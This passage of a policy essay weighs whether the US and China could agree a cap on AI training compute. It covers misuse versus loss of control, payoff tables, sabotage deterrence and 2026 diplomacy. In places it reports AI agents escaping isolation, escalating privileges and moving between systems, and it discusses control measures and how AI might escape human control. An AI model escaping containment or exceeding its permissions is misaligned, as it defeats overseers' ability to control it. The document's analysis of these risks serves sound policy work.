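The asteroid comparison also supports their opponents' case. If preparing a mission to deflect an asteroid took ten years and confirming its path took five, a sensible government would start preparing before it was sure. Astronomers can also observe an asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas the most direct way to find out whether a superintelligence would obey people is to build one.

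Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their preferred policies could be dangerous if superintelligence is possible. They write that nonproliferation "might help to contain a superintelligence", and that fostering open-source AI risks letting one get out of control. For now, they recommend cautiously promoting open models while preparing to change course. That plan works only if clear warnings arrive early enough to act on, and supporters of a training ban doubt that they will.

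*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the view of AI as a mere tool but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right for other reasons. That position is reasonable for misuse, because resilience helps whether or not AI is a mere tool. For loss of control, the policy depends much more on whether people can keep advanced AI under control.

### What the authors changed in 2026

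Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their position in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

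Their main remedy is now AI control, which means putting safeguards outside the model rather than training it to behave differently. They say known control methods would have prevented the attack. They expect that better methods will be necessary as agents improve, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies organise and supervise their work as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development.

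They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding it. This is somewhat reassuring about those agents, but the public hears only about incidents that someone noticed, so the known clumsy escapes don't rule out skilful ones that went undetected.

After the revision, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with supporters of a cap that a model can cause harm before release, but not on what to do about it. The two sides disagree about whether control will still work on much more capable models. Testers could narrow that disagreement by giving agents increasingly strong incentives to escape from well-designed isolation and measuring whether the success rate rises with each generation of models. A steady rise despite better controls would strengthen the case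 for a cap.

### The same skills in different hands

The same abilities can enable both misuse and loss of control. CSIS points out that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both; for example, one that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned. The two risks overlap when an agent carries out much of a harmful task in pursuit of goals its operators did not intend. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw, gained higher privileges and moved between systems, as a human intruder would.

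Misuse and loss of control overlap most in cybersecurity, because an AI agent can do most of the work itself. CSIS finds it hard to argue that rogue agents will soon be able to make biological weapons, though it thinks AI could strengthen a well-resourced laboratory or a capable insider.

Misuse can also lead to loss of control. For example, a criminal could deliberately release an agent that nobody can recall. Misuse becomes more likely as powerful AI spreads to more developers, and MIRI's researchers note that this spread also makes it harder for all of them to pause together, which increases the risk of loss of control.

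The distinction remains useful because it determines which remedies can work. Isolation and monitoring can restrain an agent whose operators want it restrained, but they do not help when the operator is a criminal with an open-weight model. Vetting customers keeps out some criminals but does not stop an agent that misbehaves inside the company. Repairing software and screening DNA orders help in both cases because they do not depend on who is behind the attack.

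A cap also works whether a person or the AI itself would have used the dangerous capability, which helps when officials cannot tell whether misuse or loss of control will come first. But the two reasons can call for different caps, because a few guarded models above the limit would be acceptable if the aim is to prevent misuse, but not if it is to prevent loss of control.

### A treaty that names both reasons

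A treaty that names both misuse and loss of control as dangers, as Miotti's preamble does, has to use the lower of the two caps they imply and the stricter set of exemptions. Governments could not exempt their own military laboratories, for example, because good security against theft does not prevent loss of control.

Such a treaty also needs emergency plans. Miotti would require states to show that they can stop a training run at the limit and keep a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by cutting off its users' online access. Stopping the run in time would deal with both misuse and loss of control. Cutting off access would not stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere.

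The hardest problem is deciding when to relax the cap. Miotti's draft makes this depend on whether an international agency can build advanced AI safely, but it does not define "safely". An agency might be able to control such a system in its own laboratory without knowing how to prevent criminals from misusing copies of it.

Finke describes possible tests for each danger. For misuse, states could require a capable model to withstand skilled testers who try to make it produce harmful material. In one effort, testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded within five days. For loss of control, states could require researchers to fully explain a model's outputs in terms of concepts inside it that people can understand, though nobody has yet agreed on a precise version of this test.

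Passing one test would not mean passing the other. A model might refuse to help any criminal and still pursue its own goals, and one that researchers understood completely might still obey whoever stole it. If each test had an even chance of being passed within ten years, and the two were independent, the chance of passing both in that time would be one in four. A treaty with both conditions could therefore last much longer than a treaty with only one.

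Finke recommends that the conditions address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. Under his plan, a new organisation would propose them during the treaty's first five years. If the members could not agree on them by the end of that period, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Covering more dangers gives members more to disagree about, so a dispute over how to measure misuse could end a ban that some members wanted mainly because of superintelligence.

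Drafters could reduce this risk by separating the two purposes. One article could ban training above the cap to prevent loss of control, and another could set rules on publishing models, securing parameters and screening DNA to prevent misuse. Each article would have its own conditions for being relaxed, so better screening would not be a reason to raise the training limit. However, governments worried only about misuse might accept the second article and refuse the first.

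## Which capability rival states would both want to stop

Governments are unlikely to ban training to prevent a dangerous capability they think they can use to their own advantage. The United States and China matter most because their companies train most of the leading models, and a cap that bound only one of them would help the other. Either state might want a capability for itself, fear the other having it, or think it would harm both countries whoever had it. The best candidates for a joint ban are capabilities that neither state has much use for and that could hurt both.

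| Target | Would a state want it? | Would it fear a rival having it? | Would it harm both, whoever had it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Yes, if it expected to stay in control | Yes | Yes, if nobody could control it |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Only if people lost control of the results |
| Autonomous replication | Rarely | Somewhat | Yes, if the copies spread |
| Weapons help for terrorists | No | No, the fear is of terrorists | Yes |
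| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Only if criminals or uncontrolled agents had it |

Rival states come close to sharing an interest in preventing autonomous replication, because armed forces have little use for a weapon they cannot recall. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Russian oil company Rosneft. A spy agency might still want a self-copying AI agent that can survive inside a rival's network. Rival states therefore share an interest only in preventing copies that nobody can recall, not every agent that can copy itself.

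Automated AI research would be much harder to give up because it would improve both a country's commercial and military AI. A rival would have good reason to fear that the country's lead would keep growing.

### If a state expects to control superintelligence

For superintelligence, the answers depend on whether anyone could control it. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to build it or stop. The numbers below are invented, and each cell gives A's result first and B's second. A state scores 10 if it builds superintelligence first and −10 if the other state does. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, which averages to 0, but racing lowers each state's score by 2, to −2.

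| Controllable | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A builds** | 10, −10 | −2, −2 |

A does better by building, whether or not B builds. It gets 10 instead of 0 if B stops, and −2 instead of −10 if B builds. B faces the same payoffs, so both build and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty could get both states to 0, but only if each could catch the other cheating early enough that cheating would not be worthwhile.

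A state that expects to win may not want the treaty. With an 80% chance of winning, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 4 from the race, more than the 0 it would get from a ban. On these numbers, any state that puts its chance of winning above 60% would refuse the treaty.

American officials talk as if the United States will probably win the AI race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the country is "obviously" ahead, and President Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Chinese state media and commentators say Washington asked for AI talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, July 2026). Both states can believe they have a better than even chance of winning, even though at most one of them can be right.

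### If nobody could control it

The next table assumes that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control and cost every country 100.

| Uncontrollable | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |
| **A builds** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

Neither state can now gain by building first. If both are sure of this, they have no reason to cheat on a ban.

Governments do not know which table describes their situation. If a government puts the chance that superintelligence is uncontrollable at p, building it while the rival stops is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which is negative when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A government with a higher estimate would rather stop, provided it was sure that its rival had stopped too.

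If the rival is building anyway, stopping gives up the chance of winning without preventing the disaster. With p at 20%, a state can expect −28 if it stands aside and −21.6 if it joins the race. Joining would then be worse only if it raised the chance of disaster by more than about 6.5 percentage points, for instance because both sides started skipping safety tests. Two governments that both fear superintelligence could therefore still race to build it if neither could verify that the other had stopped.

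Even a small chance of disaster can outweigh a large lead. The state with an 80% chance of winning would prefer a joint ban once p passed about 4%. That threshold depends on the invented loss of 100, and with a loss of 20 it would rise to about 17%. Two governments with identical interests could easily disagree about a ban because they estimated p differently.

The dispute over a superintelligence ban is therefore partly about belief. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has taken a more measured tone. The difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Xi said in September that the two countries have "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI development under human control, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).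 Xi may be more worried than Trump, but in public he also assumes that control is possible, which puts both leaders closer to the first table.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is less confident. He wrote in a November 2026 essay, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that he finds it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence.

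### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Wang had earlier co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a plan for rival states to restrain each other without a treaty, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They argue that a state would feel threatened by a rival's bid for superintelligence because success could leave the rival dominant and failure could release a system that nobody controls. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project, first through spying and cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

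Their argument does not require the two governments to agree about whether superintelligence can be controlled. Successful sabotage would replace the builder's payoff of 10 in the first table with a loss. If that loss were 3, building alone would not be worthwhile if the rival had more than about a 77% chance of wrecking the project.

This standard is demanding because the rival has to find the project, recognise what it is for and be able to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats AI that improves AI by itself as an especially dangerous step, but this step has no clear beginning and could happen in an ordinary data centre. A state that mistook a harmless project for this step might bomb it and start a war.

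Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold if it began when tests found a capability such as hacking, because militaries want those capabilities. This is a good objection to a ban on cyber capability, but a weaker one to a compute cap in general. A cap could make deterrence safer, because a training run above an agreed number of FLOP is much easier to recognise than an attempt at superintelligence. The agreed limit would stop being useful once better methods made smaller runs dangerous.

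### Terrorists and cyber tools

The two governments can oppose terrorists who want biological weapons without settling any of this. Semafor reported that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two sides would use talks to look for practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended something similar in *A Tale of Two Presidents in Beijing*.

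The aim is also popular in the United States. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* cites a poll in which 77% of respondents supported a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and 9% opposed it. The institute is an advocacy group that supports Trump, and the question included no cost to American companies, so the result is weak evidence of support for a limit on training.

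Both governments also oppose cyberattacks by terrorists, but they want the same tools for themselves. Officials in Washington and Beijing increasingly see advanced AI as an intelligence tool and a potential cyber weapon, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent alleges Chinese models have been used in cyberattacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. On that view, a Chinese advance in cyber capability is a reason to train stronger American models.

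An earlier agreement between the two countries avoided this problem by not restricting hacking tools. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. They did not restrict ordinary espionage, and both countries kept the ability to do it. American officials later accused China of breaking even this limited promise.

Even if both countries want to keep AI from terrorists, a rule against publishing dangerous models would hurt China's industry more than America's. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. Bessent's remarks about "dangerous" Chinese models could make Beijing suspect that the rule has a commercial motive.

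### The Biological Weapons Convention

Cold War rivals agreed to give up a whole class of weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain served as its depositaries. The convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful justification.

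The United States gave up little by joining, because President Nixon had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. Germ weapons were unpredictable, poorer countries could copy them cheaply, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Judged by the three questions in the first table, biological weapons were an easy target for a treaty.

The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia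 admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Convention had no inspectors who could have found any of this, and agreement on the aim did not assure either side that the other was not building. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting their sites in 1991. His account fits the uncertain case above, in which a state that thinks its rival is building has little reason to stop.

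A compute cap would be easier to check than a ban on biological weapons in one respect, because an inspector can count FLOP without judging anyone's intentions. The same fermentation tank can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector has to judge what its owner intends.

The Convention also survived the Soviet programme that violated it, because that programme did not set off a pandemic. A treaty against superintelligence might not survive a violation on that scale.

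### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have so far agreed on who should make military decisions and how to talk to each other about AI. They have not announced any limit on training compute.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few aims concerning AI would be easier for them to share, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war. Their statement covered how armed forces use AI and did not limit which models anyone could train.

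Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. When reporters asked what guardrails the two had discussed, he said "standard guardrails" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026).

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China committed in writing to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American text calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls them the "AI Dialogue", but the versions quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise almost identical. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also refers only to AI. The American name is therefore not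 evidence that the talks concern AI that surpasses humans.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be valuable. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and asks how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate.

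Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main reported result concerned military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work.

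According to Frudd, Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" after the meeting and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but gave no details. China's account was similarly general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that they should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

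Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Such controls slow China's training without limiting that of the US. China would have to be convinced that a joint cap was more than an extension of these controls.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of early December, there is little reason to expect them to agree to limit AI training there. The United States has narrowed the agenda to deregulation, energy and new technology, including AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

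### What each side calls dangerous

The two governments' written policies on AI overlap more than their diplomacy suggests. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the national-security risks of advanced AI. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 also warns that AI could help non-experts obtain such weapons and could automate the search for software flaws. It goes further, describing a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* points out that China's frameworks are optional for companies. The warning therefore shows that officials have considered the danger, but not that they would give anything up to avoid it.

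Scientists from both countries have gone further than their governments. At a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeared in September 2025 with signatures from more than 200 prominent people. It asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 and offered examples rather than a fixed list.

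| Danger | US Action Plan, 2025 | Chinese framework, 2024 | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Global Call's examples, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyberattacks | Listed | Listed | If autonomous and seriously harmful | If agents could disrupt infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Not listed | Listed | Without human approval | Without human approval |
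| AI that improves AI | Not listed | Not listed | Without human approval | Without human approval |
| AI escaping human control | Not listed | Listed | As power-seeking and deception | As systems nobody can switch off |

Help with weapons is the only danger that all four documents describe in much the same way. They all mention cyberattacks too, but the scientists' red line covers only attacks that AI carries out by itself, so a state's hackers could still use AI as a tool. Armed forces could accept that red line more easily than a ban on the capability itself.

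None of the four documents proposes a compute cap. The Beijing scientists come closest, asking countries to register training runs above certain levels of compute or capability, but crossing that threshold would only trigger registration. Their five red lines restrict what AI systems can do, so a government could endorse all of them and still reject any particular limit in FLOP.

### The easiest aim to agree on

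Rival states have the strongest shared interest in stopping AI from helping terrorists develop weapons. Both governments oppose such help, their policies already name it, and neither would lose a military advantage by preventing it. But a compute cap is poorly suited to this aim. A cap low enough to make a difference would forbid much of what both countries' AI companies sell, while DNA screening and tighter security for model parameters would cost them much less.

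The two powers might also choose a cap that bound everyone except themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires its other members to go without nuclear weapons. A cap that exempted well-guarded American and Chinese laboratories would suit both governments and could help keep dangerous models from terrorists, but those laboratories could go on racing towards superintelligence. Other countries would have reason to object, and China might not want to offend them, since it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July, most of them in the global South, according to Asia Times.

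A cap is better suited to preventing superintelligence than to preventing the other dangers, because superintelligence probably needs large training runs and might be impossible to contain afterwards. But the two governments would both want the cap only if they took the risk of losing control of it seriously, and neither seems to in public. Although shared interest is a sensible basis for choosing what to negotiate first, it is a poor basis for deciding which danger a cap should prevent.

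Starting with the easier aims could still make the harder one more achievable. American and Chinese inspectors who checked how companies guard their parameters would learn how to work in each other's data centres. If testers in both countries ran the same containment tests on their own models and found each generation harder to contain, the two governments might raise their estimates of p at about the same time. Reassuring results would rightly weaken the case for a ban.

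This would require the governments to tell each other about incidents involving their own models. An incident channel limited to reports of attacks on the other country would miss much of the relevant evidence, such as an agent that broke out of a test but was caught before it got outside the lab.
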